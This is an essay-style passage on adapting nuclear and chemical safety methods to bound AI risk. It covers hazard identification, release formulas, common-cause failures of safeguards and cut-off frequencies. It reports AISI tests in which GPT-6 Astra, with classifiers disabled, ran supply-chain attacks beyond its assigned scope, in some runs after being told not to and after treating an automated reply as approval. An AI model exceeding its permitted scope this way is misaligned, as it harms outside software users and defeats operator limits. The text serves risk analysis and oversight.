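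This search is broader than a discussion limited to the best-known dangers, and it gives reviewers a record of where the assessors looked. Its main weakness is that the hazards at the lowest level are only illustrations, so the assessors have to supply the rest. They may still answer poorly when a heading prompts them to consider a hazard. The West Fertilizer Company, for example, wrote "no" in the part of its plan that covered fire and explosion risks.

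Raising one item at a time can also miss a danger that appears only when three or four rise together, and the check for interactions depends on the assessors noticing which ones matter. The "highest plausible level" is a judgment too, much like the old judgment about which reactor accidents were credible. Wisakanto and colleagues trade depth for breadth, and say they prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question". This is sensible for finding neglected risks, but a mediocre answer may not give the reliable upper bound that a bounding argument requires.

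### Combining attackers, targets and methods

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a research organisation, say that the taxonomy gives analysts a systematic choice of scenarios, but potentially an overwhelming one. They build scenarios from three shorter lists of attackers, targets and types of attack. For cyberattacks, they use a five-level scale of attackers that runs from hobbyists to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The targets come from government lists of critical sectors, such as health care and transport, and the types of attack come from a study of real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. Together the lists give 560 combinations.

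The team then reduces these combinations to a manageable set. It prefers those that have been common, but includes a few novel ones for variety. It removes implausible ones, such as a hobbyist attacking a well-guarded defence target. It also makes sure the remaining scenarios reflect how AI could help attackers, by making them more skilled, letting them attack more often, or making new kinds of attack possible. Cybersecurity experts check the choices.

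The grid makes omissions easier to spot, since a reviewer can point to a combination and ask why it is missing. But anything missing from the three lists is also missing from the grid, and leaving out one of the five levels of attacker would remove 112 of the 560 combinations. Each combination has a single target, so the grid does not include an attack on hospitals and power stations together. Covering such attacks by pairing combinations would mean considering 156,520 pairs. An accident without an attacker needs a different grid. Murray and colleagues intend their method to extend to AI systems that escape human control, but they do not claim that it works for diffuse harms such as job losses.

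Whether it is reasonable to prefer common attacks depends on what the analyst wants to show. The figures below are invented.

| Type of attack | Incidents in ten years | Damage per incident | Average damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransom demand to a hospital | 200 | $5 million | $100 million |
| Theft from a bank | 50 | $20 million | $100 million |
| Sabotage of a waterworks | 1 | $300 million | $30 million |
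| Long blackout across a region | 0 | $20 billion | None recorded |

An analyst who keeps only the two common types covers $200 million of the $230 million in recorded damage per year, or 87 per cent. That may be good enough for estimating ordinary losses. But if a developer wants to show that no single incident will do more than $500 million of damage, the only type that matters is the blackout, which the analyst has left out. The other three types stay below the limit even without safeguards.

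When setting a bound, an analyst can safely drop a combination only if it is impossible, if a scenario still in the set covers it, or if it is rare enough to leave out under premise 5. A record of past attacks is evidence only of rarity, and AI may change how common an attack is. Hobbyists may have left defence targets alone because they lacked the skill, which a capable model could supply. A scenario in which a state makes one careful attempt on the same target does not cover thousands of clumsy attempts by hobbyists, which could overload the people who investigate suspicious accounts.

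Murray and colleagues reduce this problem by adding scenarios in which AI makes a difference. This helps, but it still depends on experts to think of the new possibilities. They aim for a set of *representative* scenarios, which suits their main purpose of estimating how much AI adds to the risk. They also suggest that a safety case could use the results as evidence that "all key hazards have been identified and estimated". A representative set cannot support that claim without a separate argument about the combinations left out.

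One of their experiments suggests a way to look for such gaps. They secretly falsified three of the 12 probability estimates they sent to a cybersecurity expert, along with the supporting reasons, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it involved only one expert and tested whether he could spot wrong numbers rather than missing scenarios. A team could test completeness in a similar way by deleting a few important scenarios and checking whether reviewers notice they are missing.

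### Starting from the harm

Analysts can also start from the harm they want to prevent, which means that they need no full list of the model's capabilities. *System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) is a method of this kind, already common in aviation, the car industry and rail. It treats accidents as failures of control, where the controllers may be people, programs or AI agents. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, proposes it for advanced AI. He found that developers' safety frameworks mention workshops, expert discussions and forecasts, but describe no systematic way of identifying hazards. The analysis has four stages:

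1. List the losses to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them. (STPA calls these conditions "hazards", a different use of the word from a toxic substance or a dangerous capability.)
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, showing the commands and the feedback.
3. For each command, consider what happens if nobody gives it, if someone gives it when it does harm, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, and if it lasts too long or stops too soon.
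4. Work out what could cause each unsafe command or missing command.

At Three Mile Island, an analyst at stage 3 would have had to consider that an operator might cut the flow from the emergency pumps while the core needed water. For an AI agent, one command might be to stop. A human reviewer might fail to give that command, give it after the agent has sent out confidential data, or give it while the agent is halfway through moving a hospital's records, leaving neither the old system nor the new one with a full set. The reviewer might also restart the agent before anyone has found the fault. The analyst can foresee all of these errors without knowing how good the agent is at hacking.

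There is some evidence that STPA finds real faults. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in the company's services. Google judged afterwards that finding them earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents", though this judgment concerned the reliability of ordinary services. Mylius also applied STPA to an AI agent working inside a company, and concluded that it can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss.

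In that demonstration, though, he took a list of 18 hazards from an existing threat model and followed up one. STPA helped him find more ways a known hazard could arise, but he still needed the list to start. The diagram can also be incomplete. At West, analysts could have drawn the ammonia tanks with all their valves, hoses and operators, and answered every question at stage 3, without including the warehouse.

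A simpler approach is to choose a severe outcome and work backwards. The analyst asks what could directly cause the outcome, then what could cause each of those causes, and continues until the chains of causes reach something an AI system could contribute. Engineers often draw the result as a fault tree, which also shows whether several causes must occur together or one is enough.

This would have worked well at West. An analyst could have asked what might kill many people in the town and answered poison, fire or a blast. A blast needs something explosive, and the site had 40 to 60 tons of ammonium nitrate in wooden bins. The analyst would have needed to know some chemistry and walk around the site, but not to have the EPA's list.

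For AI, the analysis might start from an outcome such as a two-week regional blackout. Electrical engineers could list possible causes, such as damaged equipment, disabled control software, deceived operators or a fuel shortage. AI specialists could then ask how an AI system might contribute to each. Most of this tree of causes would stay useful when a new model came out, because the ways of causing a long blackout change more slowly than AI models' abilities.

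The tree still covers only the outcomes that somebody chose, so an analyst looking for single disasters would miss many small frauds that add up to a large loss. Each branch point can also leave out a cause. Adding "anything else" makes any list of causes logically complete, but the analyst then has to find evidence that "anything else" is rare or harmless.

Murray and colleagues, who break events into steps by a similar method, warn that detailed steps will inevitably miss some routes that an expert might have allowed for in an overall judgment. They therefore stop dividing a step when choosing its parts would introduce more error than leaving it whole. Wisakanto and colleagues trace paths both forwards from the system and backwards from the harm, so that a path missed in one direction may be found in the other.

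### Limiting tools, data and permissions

A developer who cannot list everything a model could do may still be able to limit what a particular system can do. The chemical industry has a comparable option. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board reports that mixing ammonium nitrate with limestone "practically eliminates any risk of explosion" in storage, transport and handling, while the fertilizer keeps its value to crops. Such mixtures are common in Europe. A facility that stocked only the mixture would have much less need to foresee every way a fire could start.

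A developer can do something similar with an AI agent by deciding which actions the agent needs for its job, blocking all others, limiting each permitted action, and calculating the most harm that any sequence of permitted actions could do. Suppose a shop's agent can issue refunds of at most $100 each and at most 500 a day. It can lose no more than $50,000 a day in refunds, or $350,000 if someone checks the account once a week. These maximums don't depend on how clever or badly behaved the agent is, as long as the payment system enforces the limits. A written instruction would be less reliable because the agent might ignore it.

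This method comes closer than the others to weighing an inventory, but the ceiling applies only to refunds. The agent also writes to customers, and it could persuade them to send money elsewhere or reveal their card numbers. It could also disclose any customer records it can read. It is hard to set a similar ceiling on text, and some text, such as instructions for making a weapon, is itself hazardous.

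The developer could instead remove dangerous knowledge, for instance by leaving certain documents out of the training data. But a model with a search tool might find the same documents online, a user might upload them, or the model might infer the missing parts from the rest of its training data. As with the refunds, the analyst has to consider every way the model could get the material, not only the one the developer has blocked.

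Limits can also stop holding when conditions change. The limestone mixture can become explosive again if certain other chemicals contaminate it. Similarly, a customer can invalidate a calculated limit by giving an agent a new tool. Wisakanto and colleagues count unintended access among affordances, so a developer who relies on restricted permissions has to look for accidental connections as well as check the official ones.

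A permission rule also differs from limestone because it leaves the dangerous ability in place. If the rule fails, the system may be able to do everything the model can do, so the analyst has to treat the rule as a credited safeguard. A missing connection is more like limestone, since an agent with no link to the banking system has no payment rule to break. Both kinds of restriction suit an agent with a narrow job better than a general assistant, which people value for its range of uses. Neither helps once a developer has published the model itself, because anyone can then connect it to other tools.

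### The dispute over completeness

Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. They say that engineers in fields such as nuclear power and aerospace can specify and bound how a system may fail, but that nobody can yet do this for the most advanced AI. They leave coverage of what they call the "risk universe" as an open question. To illustrate the difficulty, they point to a public repository of AI risks, whose many entries vary widely and often overlap. Even with a list this long, a reader cannot tell which risks are missing.

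Reactor engineers also had incomplete lists of accidents, but they knew how much radioactive material a reactor contained, so they could assume a large release without knowing every way it might happen. Gaps in their lists were less dangerous because the inventory limited how much any accident could release. AI developers usually lack both a complete list of accidents and a comparable limit, unless they can impose one by restricting the system.

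Researchers disagree about what to do in the meantime. Murray and colleagues think that decision-makers can work with a well-chosen sample. Wisakanto and colleagues want a broader search and recommend an ample buffer for risks that nobody has foreseen, but it is hard to say how large such a buffer should be. Mylius argues that without a systematic method, nobody can be highly certain that a safety case covers every significant risk. That seems right, though even a systematic method may not be enough. Jackson and colleagues call the taxonomy approach robust and defensible, but their endorsement is not independent, because those colleagues include Wisakanto and two of the SaferAI method's authors.

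Analysts can at least estimate how much they have missed, by a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose two teams separately list the hazards of the same AI system. Team A finds 40, Team B finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. Team B has therefore found 24 of Team A's 40, or 60 per cent. If it found the same share of all the hazards, its 30 are 60 per cent of the total, which is then about 50. In general,

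estimated total = (number on list A × number on list B) ÷ number on both lists.

The two lists together contain 46 different hazards, so about four are still missing. The estimate doesn't measure how severe those four are. It also depends on the teams searching independently and on every hazard being equally easy to find. If both teams have read the same papers and focus on the same well-known dangers, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. Two teams at West who both started from the EPA's list would have produced identical lists, and the formula would have given an estimate of zero missing hazards.

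## Release pathways and the credit given to safeguards

After listing every hazard, an analyst has to work out how much of each could reach people. Premise 3 requires assumptions about that amount that are at least as bad as reality, and premise 4 requires safeguards that keep the harm within the limit. For radioactive dust, American nuclear engineers deal with both premises by multiplying a few numbers together.

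### The five-factor formula

The US Department of Energy (DOE) oversees laboratories and waste sites that handle plutonium and other radioactive materials outside reactors. In a 1994 handbook for such sites, it compiled experiments on how much material becomes airborne when something spills, burns or explodes. DOE estimates a release by multiplying five factors:

amount released = material at risk × damage ratio × airborne release fraction × respirable fraction × leak path factor.

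In this invented example, a fire breaks out in a store that holds 100 units of radioactive powder.

| Factor | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Material at risk | Amount that the accident could reach | 100 units |
| Damage ratio | Share of it that the accident actually affects | 0.1 |
| Airborne release fraction | Share of the affected material that gets into the air | 0.001 |
| Respirable fraction | Share of the airborne material fine enough to reach the lungs | 0.5 |
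| Leak path factor | Share of this that leaves the building | 1 |

The fire affects 10 units and lifts 0.01 units into the air. Half of that is fine enough to breathe in, and with nothing to stop it, all of it leaves the building:

100 × 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.005 units.

If the air leaves through a filter that passes 1 per cent of the particles, the last factor falls from 1 to 0.01, and the release falls to 0.00005 units.

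If the analyst sets every factor at least as high as it could be in any accident of the group, the product will be at least as high as any real release, as premise 3 requires. But it is hard to know whether the factors are high enough. Burning powder behaves differently from dropped powder, so a fraction measured in one kind of accident may be much too low for another. DOE offers its values only for use "when the data are applicable".

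Analysts can also count the same protection twice. Suppose 90 of the 100 units are in containers that would survive the fire. The analyst can either leave out those 90, so that the material at risk is 10 units and the damage ratio is 1, or include all 100 and use a damage ratio of 0.1. Either way, the fire affects 10 units. An analyst who makes both adjustments will get 1 unit, which is ten times too low.

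An AI developer could mistakenly count the same safeguard twice when assessing a model trained to refuse dangerous requests. Such a model may do badly on a test of dangerous skills because it refuses most of the questions. If the developer records the result as low capability and then credits the refusals as a safeguard, the refusals lower the estimated risk twice.

### Why the unmitigated figure comes first

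The unmitigated release is 0.005 units, and comparing it with the limit shows how much depends on the filter. If the limit were 0.01 units, the plant would meet it without a filter, and nobody would have to prove that the filter worked. If the limit were 0.001 units, the filter would have to stop at least 80 per cent of the particles. A filter that stops 99 per cent would meet that limit comfortably, but the neighbours' safety would depend on it.

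Starting the analysis with the filter in place would be circular. At 0.00005 units the fire looks trivial, so the analyst might drop it. The plant's managers would then have no record of why they needed the filter, and might let it deteriorate. Analysts at DOE sites therefore document each major accident with and without the safeguards, so that a reviewer can see why they chose each safeguard.

In an unmitigated analysis, the analyst assumes the filter is absent but does not assume that all the powder becomes airborne, because the physics of the accident still applies. Safeguards are harder to separate from inherent properties in an AI model, because its tendency to refuse is partly a property of the model and partly something the developer added for safety. If further training could remove the refusals, it seems more sensible to treat them as a safeguard.

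The analyst needs more than the manufacturer's measurement to credit the filter with stopping 99 per cent of the particles. The filter must work in the conditions of the accident, when smoke may clog it or heat may damage it. All the contaminated air must pass through the filter, which must be in place and in good order when the accident happens, and that requires regular inspection. If another safeguard works alongside the filter, the analyst must also know whether one fault could disable both. Similarly, an analyst may leave a strong container's contents out of the calculation only after showing that the container would survive the accident.

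### The drum at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant

The US Department of Energy (DOE) buries plutonium-contaminated waste from the country's nuclear weapons programme at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, which opened in 1999 in a salt formation near Carlsbad, New Mexico. On 14 February 2014, an air monitor in the tunnels sounded an alarm. Plutonium and americium had escaped from the waste underground, and some reached the surface.

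Investigators could not enter the tunnels at first, so they worked in two phases. The first, reported in DOE's *Radiological Release Event at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (2014), covered the escape of radioactive material to the surface and the response. In the second, they looked for the source. According to DOE's *Accident Investigations of the February 14, 2014, Radiological Release*, an underground inspection on 30 April suggested that fire had played a part, and the investigators brought in a team of fire specialists.

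Investigators traced the release to one drum, which workers at Los Alamos National Laboratory had packed in December 2013. It contained nitrate salts, a residue of plutonium processing, mixed with organic material that included a wheat-based cat litter used to soak up liquid. Nitrates supply oxygen and organic material is fuel, so the two can react and give off heat. The mixture heated until the drum burst.

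The site's safety analysis had assumed that arriving waste met the acceptance rules, which barred waste that could ignite or react chemically. An analyst who trusts those rules can treat a sealed drum as nearly harmless unless somebody drops, crushes or sets fire to it. This drum became dangerous without any such accident because it produced its own heat. The acceptance rules were in effect a safeguard, and they failed at Los Alamos before the drum reached the site.

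A second safeguard only partly worked. When the monitor sounded, the ventilation began switching to route exhaust air through filters. According to the news site BTW Media, the first phase of the investigation found that some contaminated air bypassed the filters through leaking dampers, the movable plates that should have sealed off the unfiltered route. The investigators judged that the unfiltered release was preventable.

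A small leak of this kind can matter more than the quality of the filter. If a share *b* of the air goes round the filter, and the filter passes a share *q* of the particles that reach it, then

leak path factor = *b* + (1 − *b*) × *q*.

Suppose 5 per cent of the air goes round a filter that lets through 1 per cent of the airborne material. The leak path factor is then about 0.06, six times what the analyst would assume from the filter alone. In the invented fire, the release would be about 0.0003 units instead of 0.00005. With a filter ten times better, the leak path factor would still be about 0.05.

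The release did little damage to health. East Idaho News' *Federal Investigators Issue Report on Radiation Leak at US Waste Dump* reports that 21 workers tested positive for low-level exposure, and the EPA found no public health concern. BTW Media cites the agency's estimate that a member of the public would receive less than one millirem a year. But two assumptions behind the safety analysis proved wrong on the same night, and the small dose does not show that a more hazardous drum would have done as little harm.

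### Three factors for AI

For AI, an assessor could similarly multiply three probabilities: that a system has a dangerous capability, that somebody misuses it, and that the misuse causes harm. If the assessor puts these at 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, the result is 1 in 10,000. Using this formula, the assessor has to give a reason for each figure, and reviewers can see which one they disagree with.

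DOE's formula, however, gives the amount that would be released if the accident happened, so a small result means a small release. The AI formula gives the probability of a disaster. A disaster with a probability of 1 in 10,000 is as bad when it happens as one with a probability of 1 in 10, so a small result doesn't show that the harm would stay within a limit, only that severe harm would be rare.

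The AI factors also depend on one another. Suppose the assessor based the misuse figure of 1 in 100 on earlier models that lacked the capability. Few people try to misuse a model for something it can't do. Once a model can do it and people find out, the chance of misuse might be 3 in 10. The result is 3 in 1,000, which is 30 times the original estimate, even though the assessor's other two figures were right. To multiply correctly, the assessor has to estimate the chance of misuse *given that* the capability exists, and the chance of harm given both the capability and the misuse.

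Physical factors can depend on one another too. A hotter fire may damage more containers and lift more powder into the air. Engineers can repeat the fire in a laboratory and measure both effects, but how people will respond to a new capability is harder to rehearse.

A dust filter that lets 1 per cent of particles through retains the other 99 per cent, but people whose dangerous requests are blocked by an AI system can try again. If 100 attempts each had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, because people may learn from a refusal, which raises the chance, or lose their account after several, which lowers it. A developer that wants credit for its blocking rate therefore needs evidence about persistent users as well as single requests, and some way of noticing those users.

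Engineers can calculate a plant's chance of failure from the failure rates of its parts, but Wisakanto and colleagues also point out that nobody can divide a modern AI model into parts in this way. The model's behaviour may change with further training or a new release, and the system may even discover ways to fail that nobody knew about. They call this a "time-varying failure surface", meaning that the ways a system can fail, and how likely they are, change over time. Measurements of a model may therefore be out of date after a year, when a pump's failure rate would probably still be a fair guide.

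Because there is little past data on new or rare kinds of disaster, assessors are advised to use broad bands, such as tenfold ranges, instead of precise probabilities. This is more honest, but the uncertainty grows as the estimates are multiplied together. If each of three factors could lie anywhere within a tenfold range, their product could lie anywhere within a thousandfold range. An assessor who needs an upper bound has to use the top of every band.

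### Safeguards that fail together

Developers often answer doubts about one safeguard by adding another. If two safeguards each fail 1 time in 100 and their failures are independent, both fail together 1 time in 10,000. But if half of the first one's failures have a cause that also defeats the second, both fail together about 1 time in 200, which is 50 times as often.

Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. If each safeguard fails with probability *p*, and a share *β* of its failures come from the common cause, then approximately

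chance that both fail = *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)².

In the example, the first term is 0.005 and the second is 0.000025. Almost all the danger comes from the common cause, so removing every other fault in both safeguards would hardly help. A third safeguard would not help much either if the same cause defeated it.

Even with *β* at 1 per cent, the two safeguards fail together about 1 time in 5,000, twice as often as if they were independent. To be 95 per cent confident that *β* is below 1 per cent, engineers would need to examine about 300 of the first safeguard's failures and find none that also defeated the second. At one failure in 100 uses, collecting 300 failures would take about 30,000 uses.

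Filters in series are not fully independent. DOE applies a separate leak path factor to each stage of filtration, but the particles that pass through the first filter tend to be the sizes that filters catch least well. An analyst who credits the second filter with its full laboratory performance may therefore be too optimistic. AI safeguards have a similar weakness if a developer uses one model to answer requests and a copy of it to check the answers. When the first copy fails to recognise a danger, the second may fail for the same reason.

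Engineers can make safeguards less likely to fail together by using different kinds, such as a filter and an evacuation plan. An AI developer might combine automatic blocking with checks on who its users are, or with limits on what an agent can access. These fail for different reasons, but the developer still has to look for anything they share, such as the staff who configure them.

### Testing with the classifiers off

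Testers can do an unmitigated analysis of an AI model by experiment. Developers often protect a model with *classifiers*, separate AI systems that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Testers can switch the classifiers off and see what the model does.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, published a test of this kind on 28 September 2026. Before the American company OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra to the public, AISI used a simulation to examine whether the model, while working on a security test, would attack software outside that test's scope. AISI looked for *supply-chain attacks*, in which an attacker inserts harmful code into software that other people then use.

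With its cyber classifiers off, GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Among earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

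Like the release of 0.005 units in the fire, these rates show how much the safeguards still have to prevent. If, for illustration, the classifiers stopped 95 per cent of such attacks, about 0.3 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs would still end in a completed attack, as would about 1.5 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's. To bring the newer model down to the older one's level, the classifiers would have to stop almost 99 per cent. A developer that kept the same classifiers and assumed the same protection would have missed the increase in completed attacks.

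AISI switched off the classifiers but left the model's own training in place, so the test was still partly mitigated. The test also had no human supervisor. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and a supervisor might have refused. Instead, it received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval.

The 29.2 per cent figure is also not an upper limit, because other instructions or tasks might produce a higher rate. AISI considered the main weakness of its results to be that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently. The figure measures how often the attacks succeeded in the simulation, not how much harm they would do outside it. Testing with safeguards off shows what the safeguards must handle under the test conditions, but analysts still need a separate argument that those conditions are severe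 enough for a bounding scenario. Some developers try to supply that argument by training a model to be as dangerous as they can make it before testing it.

AISI noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block these attacks. It thought developers might also need monitoring and *sandboxing*, which confines a model to a closed environment, but warned that both could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee. This is another kind of dependence, because the same improvement in a model can both raise the unmitigated figure and weaken the safeguard. Similarly, in DOE's formula, a fire can be hot enough to damage the filter, although engineers can test a filter at the temperature they expect.

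Another of AISI's tests shows how many safeguards an analyst may have to keep track of. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong defences. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. AISI had disabled the models' own safeguards, and the network lacked some protections a real company might have, including staff to respond to an intrusion. A mistake in the set-up also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

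These conditions made the attack easier, but AISI said that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the models' results. Analysts cannot use the test's result directly as a bound, because the test was more severe than reality in some respects and less severe in others. A deputy technology chief at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

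An engineer can calculate an unmitigated release without causing one, but an AI tester has to run the model, and the test itself can do harm. In an earlier exercise, AISI disabled the classifiers and deliberately allowed internet access, and agents acted against real people and organisations. CyberScoop quotes AISI as acknowledging that these conditions "do not reflect how frontier models are made available to the public". A simulation protects outsiders, but it also gives the model more chances to detect that the situation is not real.

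### A safeguard that was not running

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, uses classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed that the classifiers had not run on any traffic through the company's human feedback platforms from May 2025 until April 2026. Outside contractors use these platforms to converse with the models and rate their answers.

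The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access while the filters were off and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging that would have sent suspicious exchanges for review. A developer might have counted blocking and review as two safeguards, since review can catch what blocking misses. But one setting disabled both and removed the records that could have revealed the fault.

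The remaining safeguard was contractor screening, which Anthropic had left to outside vendors. Anthropic now says many of those vendors could not have kept out even the less capable attackers it worries about. In a separate incident, a few contractors gained access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, that access included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, again without the blocking classifiers. Anthropic closed that route the day it learned of it.

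The gap does not seem to have led to serious misuse. Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything people typed on the platforms during those months, and it flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which testers look for weaknesses. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few had both harmless and harmful potential uses. This is reassuring, provided Claude Sonnet 5 flagged the conversations that mattered. However, eleven months without apparent serious misuse do not justify giving credit for a safeguard that was absent.

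Anthropic published an earlier risk report in February 2026, while the gap was open, and has since raised that report's rating of the risk from "very low" to "low". Even if the classifiers had performed perfectly in every test, the February assessment would have been wrong, because part of the traffic never reached them. The leaking dampers in New Mexico similarly let air bypass the filters. However, the share of traffic that bypassed the classifiers is a poor measure of the danger, because an attacker who learned of an unprotected route would choose it, whereas air leaks at random.

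A developer could look for such gaps by regularly sending a harmless message that the classifiers should flag through every route to its models. If no alarm followed, staff would know within a day, instead of after eleven months, that something was wrong. But the developer can only test the routes it knows about. Anthropic says that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", so a test of every route listed there would have missed the contractors' platforms. It also says that the discovery suggests an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

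## Leaving out rare scenarios when frequencies are unknown

Premise 5 allows an analyst to leave out scenarios that are rare enough, as the operator of the oil tank does with meteorites. An analyst who relies on this premise needs a frequency threshold for "rare enough" and some evidence that the omitted scenarios fall below it. Nuclear regulators have published such thresholds for decades, but the evidence is often weak even for reactors.

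### Cut-off frequencies

A *cut-off frequency* is the estimated frequency below which analysts leave a scenario out. In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's Safety Assessment Principles let an operator omit a fault inside the plant from the design-basis analysis if it is expected to start less than about once in 100,000 years. For floods, earthquakes and other natural hazards, the plant must withstand events up to the severity expected to be exceeded about once in 10,000 years. Few places have the records needed to estimate the severity of much rarer events.

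The NRC's review plan for American nuclear plants covers accidents on neighbouring property, such as an explosion on a railway. The applicant has to design against them if they could cause radiation doses above the siting limits more often than about 10⁻⁷ per year. Where data are scarce, the NRC accepts an estimate of about 10⁻⁶ per year, provided the applicant gives good reasons to think the true figure is lower.

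Analysts usually compare scenarios with the cut-off one at a time, but premise 5 is about the total frequency of the scenarios they leave out. If they leave out 1,000 scenarios at 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year each, the total is 5 × 10⁻⁴ per year, or once in 2,000 years. They can also push a scenario below the cut-off by splitting it. For example, an explosion expected at 10⁻⁶ per year can be split into 12 scenarios, one for each month, each below 10⁻⁷ per year. To prevent this, analysts have to group similar scenarios before comparing them with the cut-off.

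Guidance that the NRC endorsed in 2020 for new reactor designs sets the cut-off at 5 × 10⁻⁷ per plant per year. Analysts compare the cut-off with the upper end of the uncertainty range for each group of accidents, rather than the middle. They also keep the omitted accidents on file to check that none is drastically worse than those just above the cut-off.

### From "worst case" to "reasonably foreseeable"

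American environmental law once required federal agencies to analyse a worst case even when nobody knew how likely it was. Rules that the Council on Environmental Quality issued in 1978 required an agency to publish a worst-case analysis when it lacked important information about a project's effects and could not obtain it. The analysis had to include some indication of how probable the worst case was. In 1983 a federal appeals court applied the rules to a planned oil port at Galveston, Texas, and required the Army Corps of Engineers to analyse a supertanker losing its whole cargo in the bay.

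Critics complained that an agency could always imagine something worse, so the analysis had no natural end. In 1986 the council replaced the worst case with "reasonably foreseeable" impacts. These still included low-probability catastrophes, but only if the analysis rested on credible scientific evidence and not on pure conjecture. The Supreme Court accepted the change in 1989. The council withdrew all of these regulations in 2025.

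The 1986 rule therefore set a minimum standard of evidence but no minimum frequency. This spares agencies from having to address every invented disaster, but it favours hazards that have a record. A lack of technical evidence had also kept reactive chemicals off the EPA's list. A new AI capability may have no record, and a developer could dismiss the possible harm as conjecture for that reason alone.

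### Fukushima and the cliff edge

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) designed its Fukushima Daiichi plant, on Japan's Pacific coast, for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height that one from Chile had reached at a nearby port in 1960. TEPCO raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake of magnitude 9 cut off the plant's outside electricity, and less than an hour later a tsunami of about 14 to 15 metres arrived.

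The harm was not proportional to the height of the wave. The plant's seawater cooling pumps were 4 metres above sea level, and four of its six reactors were on ground at 10 metres. A 9-metre wave would probably have wrecked the pumps but left the reactor buildings dry. The actual wave flooded the basements that held most of the emergency generators and the switchboards that distributed their power. Only one generator could still supply electricity, and it served the other two reactors, which were on higher ground. Three cores melted, and more than 100,000 people left their homes.

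Engineers call such a point a *cliff edge*, because harm rises abruptly just beyond it. A tsunami of about 13 metres hit the Onagawa plant, which was closer to the centre of the earthquake than Fukushima. The plant stood on ground slightly higher than the wave, and its reactors shut down safely. Another metre or two of water might have caused an accident like Fukushima's.

In 2008, TEPCO's engineers calculated that an offshore earthquake could send water up to 15.7 metres high onto the site. Managers doubted the assumptions and asked for further study. A frequency estimate might not have settled the matter, because it would have relied on the same disputed geology. They could have looked for the cliff edge without any geology, by raising the water level on a drawing of the plant until it reached essential equipment. British regulators ask for this kind of check, and expect that a small change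 in a design's assumptions will not cause a disproportionate increase in harm.

AI systems can have cliff edges too. Suppose an attack takes ten steps, and an agent completes each one 80 per cent of the time. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds about 11 per cent of the time. If the agent improves to 95 per cent on each step, that rises to about 60 per cent. If a developer had built its case around the weaker agent, this modest gain in skill would make the attack more than five times as likely to work as the case assumed.

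### What a clean record can show

An analyst may be able to limit a frequency without knowing how the event would happen. The simplest evidence is a long run of uses in which it didn't happen. Let *p* be the chance of the event in one use, and let the uses be independent. The chance of no events in *n* uses is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians set this equal to 5 per cent:

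(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the *rule of three*. If the true chance were higher than 3/*n*, a clean record of this length would occur less than 5 per cent of the time.

A developer with 3 million event-free uses can therefore put an upper limit of one in a million on the probability of the event per use. But at 10 million uses a day, that limit would still allow 10 events a day. To show that the event happens less than once a year, the developer would need about 11 billion event-free uses, which would take three years to collect. The specimen safety case described earlier rejects a one in ten million chance per year of causing 1,000 deaths, which evidence of this kind could rule out only after 30 million years.

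Even these upper limits are too low, because uses of one model are not independent trials. Every copy has the same weaknesses, and many users ask nearly the same thing. If the 3 million uses consist of 3,000 groups of 1,000 near-identical requests, the record may amount to only 3,000 independent trials, and the upper limit rises to one in 1,000. A method for getting round a model's safeguards can also spread online in an afternoon, so a failure absent from the record for months can appear thousands of times the next day. The same caution applies to the weeks of incident-free deployment that Anthropic has cited as evidence for its model Claude Opus 4.6.

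A record with no reported events is clean only if somebody would have noticed an event. If monitoring catches half of all events, the upper limit doubles to 6/*n*, and if it catches none, the record gives no limit.

### Replaying real conversations before release

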